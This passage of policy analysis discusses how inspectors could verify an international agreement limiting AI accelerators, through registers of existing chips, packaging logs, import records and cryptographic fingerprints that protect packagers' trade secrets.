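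The best way to account for accelerators packaged before the agreement is to register them separately at the start. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to do this, with serial numbers where available. After that, every accelerator in a declared facility should appear in either the register or the packaging log. A state could still leave some out of the register, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that attribute 1.12 million AI chips to China without tracing them to a particular company. A state could also package extra accelerators during the 120 days and register them as old, so inspectors should enter the packaging plants on the first day rather than wait for the register to be completed. Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to remain in service for only a few years, so any old accelerators that stayed hidden would matter less over time.

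A log kept only in China would also miss accelerators packaged abroad, such as the Baidu chips packaged by Samsung. If South Korea and Taiwan joined the agreement, their packagers could keep the same records, building on the existing US list of approved packagers. Otherwise, China would have to register imported accelerators at the border. Smuggled accelerators would be in neither the packaging log nor the import register, so inspectors could still detect them in declared data centres. But finding an unrecorded accelerator would not prove that a Chinese plant had broken its limit, because it might have been smuggled in.

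Packagers would object that inspections expose trade secrets. The plant could reduce this risk by keeping the full log on site and sending the inspectorate only daily totals and a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match the log if anyone changed an entry. Inspectors would then request individual entries as needed. Customers' names could appear as code numbers unless a mismatch led to an investigation. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive data centres, and packagers with military customers might ask for the same.

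Yield would be much harder to protect, because anyone who knows how many packages the plant started and rejected can calculate it. The plant could keep it from competitors and the public, but not from the inspectorate. Governments have accepted more sensitive disclosures when they wanted an agreement enough. Baker notes that the US and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. China would also have to trust foreign inspectors not to pass its packagers' yields to the officials who write US export controls.
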